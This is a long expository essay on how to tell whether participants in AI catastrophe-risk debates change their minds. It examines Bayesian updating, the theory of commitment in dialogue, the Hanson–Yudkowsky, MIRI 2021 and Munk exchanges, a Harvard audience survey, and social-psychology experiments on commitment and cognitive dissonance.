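# Public commitment, reputation and visible changes of mind in debates about AI risk

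## What is a visible change of mind, and what can a transcript show of it?

AI catastrophe risk is the chance that advanced artificial intelligence causes human extinction or a comparably severe and lasting disaster. Researchers, company founders and commentators have argued for more than two decades about how large it is. Some think that a system much more capable than people would probably pursue goals its makers didn't intend, and that nobody yet knows how to prevent this. Others think such systems are far off, or that ordinary engineering will be enough to control them. Stated estimates run from well below 1% to above 90%, often among people who have read the same papers. In 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, began a long written exchange. At the start, Yudkowsky held that alignment, meaning getting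 an AI system to do what its makers intend, is extremely difficult. Ngo was more optimistic, partly because he expected AI systems to do most of the alignment work at some point.

People who disagree about AI risk have published many exchanges, in which prominent participants rarely give up a main point. Reputation may be the reason, since people who have publicly committed to a view may not want to drop it in front of an audience. Testing this requires defining a change of mind and working out how much of one a transcript could show.

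### Terms

A credence is how probable a person takes a claim to be, from 0 to 100%. An update is a change in a credence in response to evidence or argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the standard rule for how credences ought to change, called conditionalization. The person sets their credence to zero in every possibility that the new evidence rules out, then scales up the rest by a common factor until they sum to 100%. A person can do this without telling anyone.

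A concession is a statement that the other side was right on a point, and it may or may not reflect an update. An update is visible if the person says so where the audience can find it, and private if they have not said so in public. Either kind may concern a sub-point without changing the person's headline position, which is their overall view of AI catastrophe risk.

In this section, a private update is one that a person has kept off the public record, however easy the reasons would be to explain. Eli Tyre, writing on the forum LessWrong, uses "private belief" differently, to mean one that rests on reasons hard to show to others, such as long personal experience. Someone can announce such a belief freely without claiming that the reasons they give should convince anyone else. Tyre's category matters here because a debater whose view rests on years of hands-on work with neural networks can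 lose a written argument and still have good reason to keep that view.

### Four explanations for a transcript without concessions

Suppose two people debate for three hours and neither concedes anything of importance. For each of them, at least four explanations are open:

- The arguments gave the debater no good reason to move.
- The arguments did give a good reason, and the debater did not move.
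- The debater moved and did not say so.
- The debater moved and said so later, or somewhere else.

More than one of these can be true of the same person, on different points. Reputational stakes, meaning what someone stands to gain or lose in others' esteem, trust or support, could contribute to stubbornness, silence or delay. They play no part when the arguments were not good enough or new enough.

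Checking for that case requires knowing what the debater had heard before. If the debater answered the same argument at length in an essay five years earlier, that is good evidence that the debate brought nothing new. It would also help to give the material to informed readers who have never taken a side and record their credences before and after. If their credences hardly change, there is no need for a special explanation of why the debater's didn't. If they change a lot, the debater was either stubborn or had a change of mind and didn't say so, and the transcript can't show which.

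Finding out whether a speaker's belief changed requires a measure of credence that the audience cannot see, such as a sealed forecast before and after the debate, an anonymous survey, letters to friends, or a wager. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the usual link between credence and betting is that someone with a 20% credence in a claim should find it acceptable to pay $20 for a ticket that returns $100 if the claim is true. The entry also notes that a person who loathes the anxiety of gambling may refuse a good price on a claim they firmly believe. Bets on extinction have another problem, because someone who bets that it will happen cannot collect if they are right.

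A delayed update is easier to find, because it leaves a public trace, but harder to attribute to the debate. Phillips (2008), in *Investigating the Shared Background Required for Argument*, compares revising a belief to losing a tooth, which loosens first and takes weeks of wiggling to fall out. On this view, nobody can judge an argument's success by whether it settles the matter immediately. But new AI systems and papers also appear during those weeks, and the person may not know what changed their mind.

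### How far should a good argument move someone?

How much movement to expect from a reasonable debater is partly a matter of arithmetic, and the arithmetic is easiest in odds. Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a credence of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. Evidence multiplies them:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ probability of the evidence if it is false)

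An argument can be evidence even to a listener who already knew every premise, because the listener learns that someone can make a case this good. If such a case is twice as likely to be available when the risk is high as when it is low, then hearing it for the first time should double anyone's odds that the risk is high, whatever those odds were before.

| Credence before | Odds before | Odds after | Credence after | Change in percentage points |
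|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | 2 to 999 | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 2 to 99 | 2% | 1 |
| 20% | 1 to 4 | 2 to 4 | 33% | 13 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 67% | 17 |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | 38 to 1 | 97% | 2 |

The listener who began at 20% has moved thirteen points and would probably mention it. The listener who began at 0.1% gave the argument the same weight but would still call the risk negligible if asked. This person would need eight such arguments, each independent of the others, to reach 20%. An audience that counts percentage points will think the first listener is more open-minded, even though both handled the evidence in the same way.

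The doubling also assumed that the debater had not heard the argument before. A debater who has read the opponent's book would put the probability of hearing its main argument in the debate at about 95%, whether the claim is true or false. The ratio in the formula is then 1, so the odds don't change. Any effect the argument had came when the debater first read it, and the credence the debater brings to the stage already includes that. A further update would have to come from something unexpected, such as an unfamiliar argument, an experimental result, or a much better or worse answer to an objection than the debater had anticipated. Most people who debate AI catastrophe risk in public have been reading one another for years, so we should expect small updates from them even if they are scrupulous.

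Lewis (2023) argues in *Rational predictions often update predictably* that a steady slide in one direction is an unreliable sign of irrationality. A rational person's present credence equals the expected value (the probability-weighted average) of their future credence, but their most likely future credence can be higher or lower. Suppose someone at 20% thinks there is a 10% chance that the coming year's evidence will raise their credence to 65%, and a 90% chance that it will lower it to 15%. The average is still 20%, yet nine times in ten this person will drift downward. Lewis argues that skew of this kind is very common, especially in questions about whether something will happen by a given date.

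The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a pattern that looks worse, in which people who were not worried about AI risk try a new model such as GPT-4, are impressed, and become much more worried. He says this makes sense if they had not expected AI to improve so soon, but that if they could see the improvement coming, they should have been more worried beforehand.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, offer a way to check a whole history of credences without knowing the right credence at any point. The method is to add up the squares of the changes. For a person who updates rationally until the truth comes out, the expected total is p(1 − p), where p is the starting credence. This is 0.16 for a starting credence of 20% and about 0.001 for 0.1%. If every change were one percentage point, a person starting at 20% would make about 1,600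 changes on average, and a person starting at 0.1% about ten. The same expected total could also come from a single jump at the end. The forum post *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* favours many small steps, but a commenter doubted its assumption that a credence moves at random as events unfold.

Too much movement can count against a debater, since a rational person who starts at 50% has less than a 5% chance of total movement above 5. But Augenblick and Rabin show that no single history of very small movements can establish irrationality, so a debater who has hardly moved in a decade is not shown to be irrational by that alone. They also applied the measure to more than three thousand forecasters of nearly 300 geopolitical events and found about 20% more movement than rational updating would produce. The forecasters were revising running estimates rather than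 defending a position, so the result does not apply directly to advocates. It is still weak evidence against the idea that people are slow to update on everything.

### What a debater says and what a debater believes

In a note dated 6 November 2021, at the head of the Ngo and Yudkowsky transcript, Yudkowsky asked readers summarising it to write "Eliezer replied that" rather than phrases like "Eliezer's main reply is". The first wording reports what the reader observed, while the second infers, often wrongly, what Yudkowsky called "my latent state of mind". He added that this was not necessarily the chief reason for the request. He also noted that people arrive with different sticking points, and that his side of a conversation changes drastically to suit them. Similarly, readers can observe in a transcript that neither man conceded a point, but they are guessing if they say that neither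 changed his mind.

Philosophers of argument have made a similar distinction for decades. Charles Hamblin, an Australian philosopher, modelled a dialogue as a game in which each party has a commitment set, and each move adds propositions to the set or removes them. Walton and Johnson (2011), in their *Editors' Introduction* to a journal issue on Hamblin, define a commitment as a proposition that someone has "gone on record as accepting". Beliefs are internal and private. Public commitment, in the sense that matters for reputation, also requires stating a position under one's own name to an audience that will remember it. Walton (1993), in *Commitment, Types of Dialogue, and Fallacies*, adds that the kind of conversation matters. In a critical discussion the parties try to resolve their disagreement, whereas in a debate each side's real goal is to persuade a third party, usually the audience.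 A staged debate is therefore a poorer guide to belief than a working conversation between the same two people.

Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe developed the theory in their book *Commitment in Dialogue*, which studies when an arguer may take a commitment back. In *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion*, Krabbe (1999) distinguishes asserting a claim from conceding it, which readers of transcripts can easily confuse. Someone who asserts a claim must defend it if challenged, while someone who merely concedes it lets the other side use it as a premise without having to defend it. In Krabbe's example, Peter asks Olga whether she would agree that the almanac is right about the skating weather. She says yes, but that doesn't entitle Peter to ask her why she thinks so. Ngo's "Supposing I agree", partway through the exchange with Yudkowsky, is a concession of this kind and not a change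 of mind.

Krabbe also remarks that a person who never retracts anything, even under pressure of cogent arguments, would hardly count as a reasonable discussant. This standard is hard to apply to debates about AI risk because the disputants disagree about which arguments are cogent. Retraction carries a penalty even when nobody's reputation is at stake. In Krabbe's model, a speaker who withdraws a premise can no longer use the argument built on it, and a speaker who withdraws the opening thesis loses at least part of the dialogue. Krabbe thinks some penalty is desirable, because a discussion in which people take things back at will makes no progress.

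What someone concedes in an argument may differ from what they believe. *Belief, Rationality And The "Jurisdiction Of Argumentation"* (2010) sets out the philosopher David Godden's view that accepting a point aloud and accepting it mentally are logically and causally independent. Someone who feels outclassed may concede to a more skilful opponent but still believe their original thesis, and will act on it once the discussion ends. Another person may start reasoning from the opponent's point without ever granting it aloud. Counting concessions would therefore wrongly record a change of mind in the first case and miss one in the second.

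A debater may also defend a thesis without fully believing it. Plakias (2019), in *Publishing without belief*, argues that there is nothing wrong with publishing philosophical work one does not believe, and ends the abstract: "Do I believe these arguments? If I'm right, it shouldn't matter." Critics reply that authors usually have reasons for their doubts, and that hiding the doubts keeps those reasons from the reader. Plakias (2022), in *Publishing, Belief, and Self-Trust*, answers that readers should judge the evidence on the page, not the author's state of mind. The critics' point seems stronger for AI risk than for a topic like the metaphysics of vagueness, because governments and donors may act on what they read. Plakias confines the argument to philosophy and grants that most authors believe what they publish, so probably few debaters on AI risk advocate views they do not believe at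 all.

In *Philosophy Without Belief*, Barnett describes a milder and more likely case. A thinker can set aside the fact that able people disagree, reason through the issue alone, and sincerely defend the result, while holding a different credence when they take the disagreement into account. This can even help a group. Barnett imagines a team of five that answers yes-or-no logic problems by majority vote. One member is right 90% of the time and the other four 75% of the time, independently of one another. If everyone defers to the best player, the team is right 90% of the time. If each member votes for the answer they reached alone, the team is right about 93% of the time, even though a weaker member who has just heard the best player disagree should think their own vote is probably wrong.

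A participant in the AI debate might similarly put the risk at 50% based on the arguments alone, and at 15% after taking into account the experts who think it is small. Someone who says "50%" on stage may be reporting either kind of estimate, and few say which. If an impressive opponent lowers the 15% to 10% just by being unconvinced, the estimate based on the arguments can stay at 50%. The debater has then updated their overall estimate without finding any argument to concede.

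## What do the recorded exchanges on AI risk show?

### Hanson and Yudkowsky

From June to December 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on their shared blog, Overcoming Bias, about how suddenly advanced AI would arrive. Yudkowsky expected a "fast, local increase in capability", which became known as "foom", in which one system improves itself within weeks or hours until it is far ahead of everything else. Hanson expected something closer to the farming and industrial revolutions, with many organisations contributing over years and none gaining a dominant lead. Thousands of blog readers followed the argument, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

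The format put little pressure on Hanson and Yudkowsky, since each could take his time over a reply and neither faced a crowd. Haggstrom (2013), reviewing MIRI's book of the exchange, found both of them humble about what they knew and open to being "simply wrong". The debate still ended without agreement. The concluding part of the book includes Hanson's post "What Core Argument?" and Yudkowsky's "What I Think, If Not Why". The only post with "We Agree" in its title is in the postscript and is about cryonics.

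They debated again in June 2011, this time on stage at the trading firm Jane Street Capital, as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* records. They argued over whether the first to set off an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of the world than the pioneers of farming and industry did in their day. Before the debate, 45 people voted for Yudkowsky's side and 40 for Hanson's. Afterwards, 32 voted for Yudkowsky's and 33 for Hanson's. Hanson noted that he had "won" but that this was probably weak evidence about him, because contrarians usually win such debates. A commenter on *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* pointed out that the number of voters had fallen by 20, which was more than the change in the margin. The result would have been the same if thirteen of Yudkowsky's supporters and seven of Hanson's had gone home early and nobody had changed their mind.

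Hanson did change his position somewhat on a smaller point. He had praised Cyc, Doug Lenat's project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, because he thought AI systems were held back by how little they knew. In 2011 he wrote that Cyc "might not have enough content yet", or that Lenat might have sought the wrong content or format. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a forum post that scores both men's predictions, counts this as a partial concession. Hanson kept his case against foom, which did not depend on Cyc.

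Yudkowsky has since said several times that events favoured him. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) pointed to a program that reached superhuman strength at the board game Go after three days of playing itself, with a simpler design than its predecessor. He called this "an element of evidence" for his side. Hanson replied that one capable system built mainly around one simple tool was not much evidence either way. In the 2021 conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky went further, saying that reality had turned out "far to the Eliezer side of Eliezer" because GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, had a simpler design and more general abilities than even he had argued for (near the start of their first log).

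Strictly speaking, that is an admission of error, but an easy one to make, since the error was not having disagreed with Hanson enough. Yudkowsky has also made a harder admission. He has said he can now imagine a system scaling up to human level or somewhat beyond without the self-improvement he argued for in 2008, and that this makes it more plausible that AI could stay for a while at levels short of superintelligence. He has visibly changed his mind about part of the mechanism he had defended, which brings him a little closer to people who expect gradual change.

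Hanson later made the more modest claim that events had given him no reason to change his mind, without saying they had proved him right. In March 2023, when ChatGPT was alarming many people, he restated his position in *AI Risk Again*. He accepted that the foom scenario was logically possible but said he was disappointed that so many people thought it likely. He argued that it was an odd time to become more worried, because chatbots are especially unlike the self-improving agents with hidden intentions that worriers describe.

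The scoring post gave Hanson a slight edge overall, and its readers disagreed at length. One of them gave Yudkowsky a clear advantage on short timelines and very general designs, and Hanson a clear advantage on the importance of computing power and massive investment. The post described the the search for clear predictions in 700 pages as painful. With so few clear predictions, each man could review the same fifteen years and sincerely find little evidence against his views. Readers even disagreed about Hanson's main position. One commenter put his estimate of doom below 1%, and another replied that Hanson had put human extinction at about 30% within a year of human-level AI. If attentive readers can disagree that much about what Hanson thinks, he could change his estimate by ten percentage points without most of them noticing.

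### The 2021 MIRI conversations

The exchanges that MIRI hosted in 2021 are a much better record. Ngo and Yudkowsky started on 5 September in a Discord chatroom, with Nate Soares of MIRI moderating, and the series ran into late November. Later participants included the AI researchers Paul Christiano, Beth Barnes, Carl Shulman and Rohin Shah; Ajeya Cotra and Holden Karnofsky of the funder Open Philanthropy; the investor Jaan Tallinn; and Rob Bensinger of MIRI. The published conversations total about 199,000 words. MIRI describes them as "deliberately highly unedited and raw". The editors fixed typos, reordered some messages and removed the names of people who did not want to be cited, but cut nothing else of substance. Ngo and Soares wrote summaries as the conversation went on, and others replied to them.

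The logs are unusually good evidence on concessions because nobody cut the awkward parts and the participants were mostly typing to one another, without a live audience. The setting was not neutral, however, since MIRI hosted the discussions and a colleague of Yudkowsky's moderated them.

Yudkowsky conceded several things to Ngo. Christiano expects AI to improve fairly steadily as developers add computing power, and Ngo asked whether GPT-3 was evidence for this view. Yudkowsky called it "some evidence for the Dario viewpoint", referring to Dario Amodei, who had recently left OpenAI and whose view seemed close to Christiano's. He gave this credit because Amodei had made something like an advance prediction, but he said it was not enough to convince him that a vastly larger GPT would match a human. Ngo also asked whether Yudkowsky himself had predicted, between 2008 and 2015, what AI would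 be able to do before it reached general intelligence. Yudkowsky replied "not especially that come to mind", and said that on his model he should not expect to know this.

Later in the same log, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed the gap in intelligence between a village idiot and Einstein. Yudkowsky has long held that this gap is tiny compared with the range of possible minds, so an AI would cross it quickly. He conceded that it was "a little broader as a target than I used to think", because DeepMind's Go programs had taken a couple of years to get from professional level to world-beating, but added that such crossings still seemed to be getting faster. A little later he plainly conceded a minor point. He had recalled that the nonsense papers that fooled journals were written by people, but he looked it up, found that three MIT students had used a program, and wrote "oh, wait, I'm wrong!"

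Yudkowsky had argued that learning the specifics of how intelligence works would predictably move people towards his view. Ngo also reported an update, but in the opposite direction. He used to find one of Yudkowsky's arguments fairly compelling, that AI will rise very fast because humans did by evolutionary standards. He found it less compelling after studying the details, because the human rise depended partly on a sharp cultural shift that AI training will not repeat. Soares said that Ngo seemed to be asking Yudkowsky to "either back down from, or clarify" the claim. Yudkowsky clarified it, saying that he did not know how to make the argument in the form Ngo needed, and that giving the specifics might be harmful, since if a theory of how to build highly capable AI is true, "it is a disservice to Earth to speak it".

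Whether this caution was wise or far too convenient, Ngo never received the argument that was supposed to change his mind, so pride isn't needed to explain why he didn't change it. He and Yudkowsky also had trouble finding a test of their disagreement. Ngo asked about AI systems writing scientific papers that pass review, but Yudkowsky thought so poorly of the review system that he wouldn't count such papers as evidence against his view. Ngo called this position reasonable but said it made it harder to find tests on which they had opposing predictions.

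Ngo's best-known concession came after publication, in the public comments on one of the logs. He had been pressing Yudkowsky for bold predictions from his theory of "consequentialism", which here means planning by forecasting outcomes and picking the actions that lead to a goal. Yudkowsky objected that Ngo was wrong to look for proof that the theory was "powerful". Ngo agreed to drop the word, noting that he had not used it in his previous comment, "which I endorse more than my claims in the original debate". But he added that the theory might not be well defined enough to predict anything, which is arguably a harder objection to answer than the one he had given up.

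Bensinger opened the final log, *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*, by quoting an exchange about Shah's newsletter summary of the debate. Shah had sent a draft to both participants to check. The draft said that Yudkowsky considered it "plausible" but unlikely that narrow AI systems could do better alignment research than humans. Yudkowsky replied that it was "just not plausible". Shah had taken the word from a line in the discussion that listed the idea among the "more plausible advance-specified miracles". Shah, a careful reader working from the full text, had nearly published a concession that Yudkowsky did not think he had made.

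Giving his own opinion in the same draft, Shah accepted much of Yudkowsky's argument but kept his overall position. He was in "violent agreement" that consequentialist reasoning was a major danger and that people would build systems capable of it. But he was "still optimistic" relative to Yudkowsky, because he thought partial safety measures might hold for long enough, the systems might end up with good enough goals without much effort, and people would coordinate to avoid the riskiest things. He also asked whether the argument in the dialogue was Yudkowsky's main one, or one of several independent arguments whose loss would make almost no difference.

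Conceding one argument can leave a pessimist's overall estimate of AI risk almost unchanged. Suppose a pessimist sees six independent ways for things to go fatally wrong, each with a 50% chance. The overall risk is then 98.4%. If an opponent refutes one of the six, it falls to 96.9%, so the pessimist has good reason to sound as worried as before despite losing the argument. Yudkowsky made much the same point to Ngo in their first conversation, when he said that eliminating five reasons for failure does not help much if two harder ones remain.

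Yudkowsky and Christiano made fewer substantive concessions in their exchanges, and the clearest ones were about their own behavior. In one log, Yudkowsky declined to take "all of the blame for misunderstanding Paul's views", implying that he accepted some, and complained that Christiano spent too little time on concrete possibilities. In public comments, Christiano granted that if the two of them would do better to agree to disagree, he had been wrong to claim the epistemic high ground. They worked hard to find predictions they could bet on, and eventually agreed on a bet about AI and the International Mathematical Olympiad.

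None of the participants' main positions appears to have changed. Ngo wrote that Yudkowsky's core intuitions about intelligence were not too implausible, but not compelling enough to support the conclusions Yudkowsky drew from them. He expected further debate to run into the same differences over how far to trust abstract theories. Christiano still thought that Yudkowsky was overselling his way of thinking about the future. MIRI's summary of Yudkowsky's view in early September described the outlook as "incredibly grim", and nothing he conceded afterwards made it less grim. However, a participant's estimate of AI catastrophe risk could have risen from 10% to 15% over those three months without changing anything they wrote.

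### What readers of the logs reported

Some readers of the exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano on how fast AI will take off reported shifting toward Yudkowsky's view. Someone posted a short survey under the exchange, asking people where they stood before and after reading, on a scale from 1 (agreeing with Christiano) to 9 (agreeing with Yudkowsky). Among the 35 people who answered, the mean rose from 5.2 to 6.06 and the median from 5 to 7.

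This is weak evidence, for reasons the commenters mostly noticed themselves. The respondents had read a long post, the third in a series, then gone through the comments and clicked on a link, so they were hardly typical even of the forum. They probably gave both ratings after reading, relying on memory for the first. The two sides were also doing different things, with Yudkowsky making many arguments and Christiano mostly trying to establish what each of them believed so that they could bet on it.

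One commenter said that the log would have moved his own models towards Yudkowsky, because it contained new and somewhat compelling arguments. But he said it would have moved his overall belief away from Yudkowsky, because he had expected a stronger case. A single rating from 1 to 9 can't show both changes, so some readers who reported moving towards Yudkowsky may not have changed their overall belief.

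### The Munk debate

*Munk Dialogue on AI* (Munk Debates, 2023) records the debate with the largest live audience of the exchanges covered here. On 22 June 2023, four AI researchers debated the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat" before a sold-out Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto. Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued for it, and Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell against. Each gave a six-minute opening and a short rebuttal, followed by about 40 minutes of open discussion and closing statements. Beforehand, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it. 92% said the debate might change their minds.

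The voting system broke down at the end of the evening, and the organisers collected the second vote by email. Nobody outside the organisation seems to know how many people replied. The video ended with 61% for the motion, a fall of six points. Another account gives a swing of four points, and Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) lists a swing of 3% and a win for the opponents. All three show a shift against the motion, but a shift this small could easily come from who answered the email.

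Munk Debates (2023) announced six days later that "only 3 percent" of the audience had changed their opinions, but that figure is the net swing between the two votes. The swing would also be 3% if 20% of the audience had switched to opposing the motion and 17% had switched to supporting it. Counting the people who changed their minds requires matching each person's two votes, and none of the published figures are matched this way.

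The speakers did not change sides. Bengio told the audience that he had changed his mind about how soon superhuman AI might arrive, but he credited ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the change came before the debate. LeCun agreed with his opponents that superhuman AI was coming, though he said that people would keep it under control. His teammate, Mitchell, thought it was not in sight. There is no sign that LeCun's opponents had persuaded him that it was coming.

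Even a written summary of such a debate can misstate a speaker's main position. One summary, published soon after the debate, gave Bengio's estimate of existential risk as 10 to 50%. Bengio wrote in to say that the figure was for the chance of superhuman AI arriving at all, and that it came from a show of hands at a workshop. If the error had stood and Bengio had later given his real estimate, he might have seemed to have changed his mind.

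### The Harvard event

A smaller event in March 2026 produced better data on its audience. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people at a Harvard book talk. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, arguing that sufficiently advanced AI threatens human extinction. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments gathered from colleagues and AI safety researchers, and the audience had 13 minutes for questions. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 completed anonymous surveys before and after the event, and the researchers could match each person's two sets of answers.

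Respondents twice estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment if companies go on developing it largely unimpeded. They chose among seven bands, and the median moved up one band, from a midpoint of 50% to one of 70%. The mean rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same band both times, 29 went up and six went down.

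Movement depended heavily on how much people said they already knew about the subject:

| Prior familiarity | People | Went up | Same band | Went down | Mean change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

One other person had heard nothing about it before. The decline among experts comes from two people, and Kestin and Soares rightly treat it as tentative. The decline across the other groups is much better supported.

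The study as a whole calls for caution. Soares is president of MIRI and co-wrote the book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, with Yudkowsky. He was the speaker whose persuasiveness the survey measured, and his co-author ran the conversation on stage. People who choose to attend a talk with that title are not typical, and their median estimate beforehand was 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. The paper acknowledges that some may also have felt pressure to give a higher number after hearing the case, even anonymously. None of these problems obviously explains why the effect would shrink with familiarity, although people rated their own familiarity, and only after the event.

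### Audiences moved and speakers did not

The readers of the 2021 log and the Harvard audience reported moving towards the more worried side, while the Munk audience may have moved slightly the other way. None of the speakers in these exchanges is known to have changed their main position as a result. Reputation might explain the difference, since a well-known advocate has more to lose by changing their mind than a listener with an anonymous ballot.

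But the arguments were also new to many listeners and familiar to most speakers, and the Harvard results suggest that this matters. Self-described experts mostly kept their positions and moved much less than people who knew a little about the subject, even though everyone answered anonymously. Some experts may have had views to protect, and the answer bands were wide enough to hide a move from 42% to 58%, so the results do not rule out an effect of reputation, though a good part of the contrast between speakers and audiences would probably exist without it.

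The small number of speakers also matters. If each of the four Munk speakers had the same 80% chance of keeping their view as the Harvard experts, independently of the others, there would be a 41% chance that none of them changed their mind. If one did, we would probably not know, because the organisers in Toronto and at Harvard polled the audience but not the speakers. The comparison is therefore between listeners' anonymous answers and what the speakers chose to say aloud.

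A better test would compare confidential probability estimates from people who have taken a public position and people who haven't, where both groups know the arguments equally well. A 2023 adversarial collaboration, a joint study by people who disagreed about AI risk, at least recorded the participants' own estimates.

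## Does taking a public position make a belief harder to change?

A public commitment could keep a debater from visibly changing their mind in two ways. It could affect the belief itself by making opposing arguments seem weaker, or it could affect only what the debater is willing to say. An anonymous ballot would reveal speakers who have privately changed sides, but it would not detect an effect on belief, because speakers who have talked themselves into a view would give the same answer in public and in secret.

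Philip Tetlock, who studies political judgment, described to Beck (2017) "elastic-band shifts", in which people move towards an audience's opinion and snap back when the audience disappears. By contrast, *Influencing and Conforming*, a BCcampus textbook chapter, calls a real change in what someone thinks "private acceptance".

Most of the experiments on commitment tested students on positions they had held for only a few minutes. Their advantage over transcripts is that the experimenters decided who committed to what, so they could compare people who were otherwise similar.

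### Writing an answer down

In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), Deutsch and Gerard asked 101 students at New York University to say which of three lines was as long as a fourth. The right answer was easy to see, but on 24 of the 36 judgments the other participants all gave the same wrong answer. Deutsch and Gerard counted how often the student went along with it.

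In the face-to-face version, three accomplices of the experimenters posed as the other participants and gave their answers aloud in the same room as the student. In the anonymous version, the student sat behind a partition, answered by pressing a button, and saw the others' supposed answers as lights on a panel.

The students also handled their own first judgments differently before learning what the others thought. Some kept them in their heads. Some wrote them on an unsigned sheet that they knew nobody would collect, and later threw it away. Others signed the sheet and handed it to the experimenter. In the anonymous version only, one group wrote on a Magic Pad, a toy whose writing vanishes when the user lifts the plastic cover, and wiped it after every judgment.

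| What the student did with the first judgment | Mean errors, face to face | Mean errors, anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Kept it in mind | 7.08 | 5.92 |
| Wrote it on a Magic Pad and erased it | – | 3.90 |
| Wrote it on an unsigned sheet and threw the sheet away | 1.67 | 1.37 |
| Wrote it on a signed sheet and handed the sheet in | 2.52 | 1.38 |

Writing on paper cut the errors by between 64% and 77%. Signing the paper and handing it in made no detectable further difference. Face to face, the students who signed gave in slightly more often than those who didn't, though the gap could easily be chance. The signed sheet worked much better than the Magic Pad, but this is weak evidence that a public commitment binds harder than a private one, because the unsigned sheet was also supposed to be private and worked just as well as the signed one.

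Deutsch and Gerard's "hunch" was that students treated the unsigned sheet as public, because writing in ink on a desk feels like something other people can see. That may be right, but the sheet, unlike the Magic Pad, also kept a list of the student's earlier answers, and so a record of every time the student abandoned one. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, and with only 11 to 13 students in each of these conditions, it could have missed a modest effect of signing. It does show fairly well that some of the effect of writing an answer down needs no audience. Nobody else would ever see the Magic Pad, and the students who used it still made about a third fewer errors than those who wrote nothing.

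The experiment is weaker evidence about belief, because Deutsch and Gerard recorded the answers students gave to the group. A student who wrote down one line and then announced another probably still saw the first as correct. The commitment also helped students answer correctly. Their first judgment was correct and the pressure on them was misleading, so holding firm was reasonable.

In another version of the experiment, Deutsch and Gerard told 15 anonymous students that they belonged to a group, and that the five most accurate groups out of twenty would win theatre tickets. These students wrote nothing down beforehand and made 12.47 errors on average, more than twice as many as the anonymous students without a group, even though the prize was for accuracy. Seven of them mentioned feeling an obligation to the others. Loyalty to a newly formed group increased errors more than being face to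 face with strangers did.

### Cognitive dissonance and the 2024 replication

The most influential theory of why a commitment might change belief is cognitive dissonance, which the psychologist Leon Festinger proposed in 1957. He argued that people find it unpleasant to hold inconsistent thoughts and look for ways to relieve the discomfort. For example, a researcher who has told conferences for ten years that AI is harmless might hear a good argument that it isn't. The researcher can't take back the talks, so the easiest way to relieve the discomfort may be to find fault with the argument.

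In the classic test, Festinger and Carlsmith (1959) paid students either $1 or $20 to tell someone that a boring task was enjoyable. On a scale from −5 to 5, students paid $1 later rated the task 1.8 points higher than unpaid students did, while those paid $20 rated it only 0.4 points higher. Festinger argued that students paid $20 could justify the lie by the money, while those paid $1 had less excuse and so preferred to believe they had told the truth. Later experimenters mostly dropped the payments and varied how free people felt to refuse.

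Robert Cialdini, another psychologist, popularised a broader version of the idea in his book *Influence*. His consistency principle is that people who have taken a stand feel pressure, from themselves and from others, to behave in line with it. He argued that a stand binds people most when it is active, public, effortful and freely chosen. Deutsch and Gerard's results support the claim about active commitment, since writing an answer down mattered a great deal, but they give little sign that making it public adds anything. The largest test of the claim about free choice went against it.

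Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, ran that test in 39 laboratories in 19 countries, with 4,898 participants. They based it on a 1983 experiment with ten people per condition, which had reported an effect of 2.4 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely individual answers vary, and effects in social psychology are typically less than half of one.)

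In most of the laboratories, students read that their university was considering a substantial rise in tuition fees. Two groups then spent up to five minutes writing arguments for the rise, believing that their arguments would go to the committee studying it. The experimenter told one of these groups to begin and reminded the other that they were free to refuse. A control group wrote about other policies.

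Writing the arguments raised students' support for the fee rise by about half a point on a scale from 1 to 9, or a quarter of a standard deviation, whether or not they were free to refuse. Support averaged 2.60 among students who were free to refuse, 2.66 among those who were simply told to write, and 2.14 in the control group. The students who were free to refuse did report feeling freer. Most researchers had understood the theory to predict that these students would change their minds the most, since they couldn't tell themselves that someone had made them do it.

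Students who argued against their own view felt more uncomfortable and conflicted than the control group, as the theory predicts. But among those who were free to refuse, the more uncomfortable students ended up less favourable to the fee rise. This doesn't fit well with the idea that people change their opinions to relieve discomfort, although strong opponents of the rise may have been both more uncomfortable and less likely to change their minds.

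Critics replied that the students without a choice had not felt especially constrained, so both groups may have experienced dissonance. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, answered that nine earlier studies had found even stronger feelings of choice in their low-choice groups, yet researchers had still interpreted those results as support for the theory. They agree that one failed replication doesn't disprove cognitive dissonance. But of the hundred or so earlier experiments of this type that they list, most had fewer than 25 people per condition, and none had a plan registered before data collection. It seems unwise to rely on the large effects in that literature.

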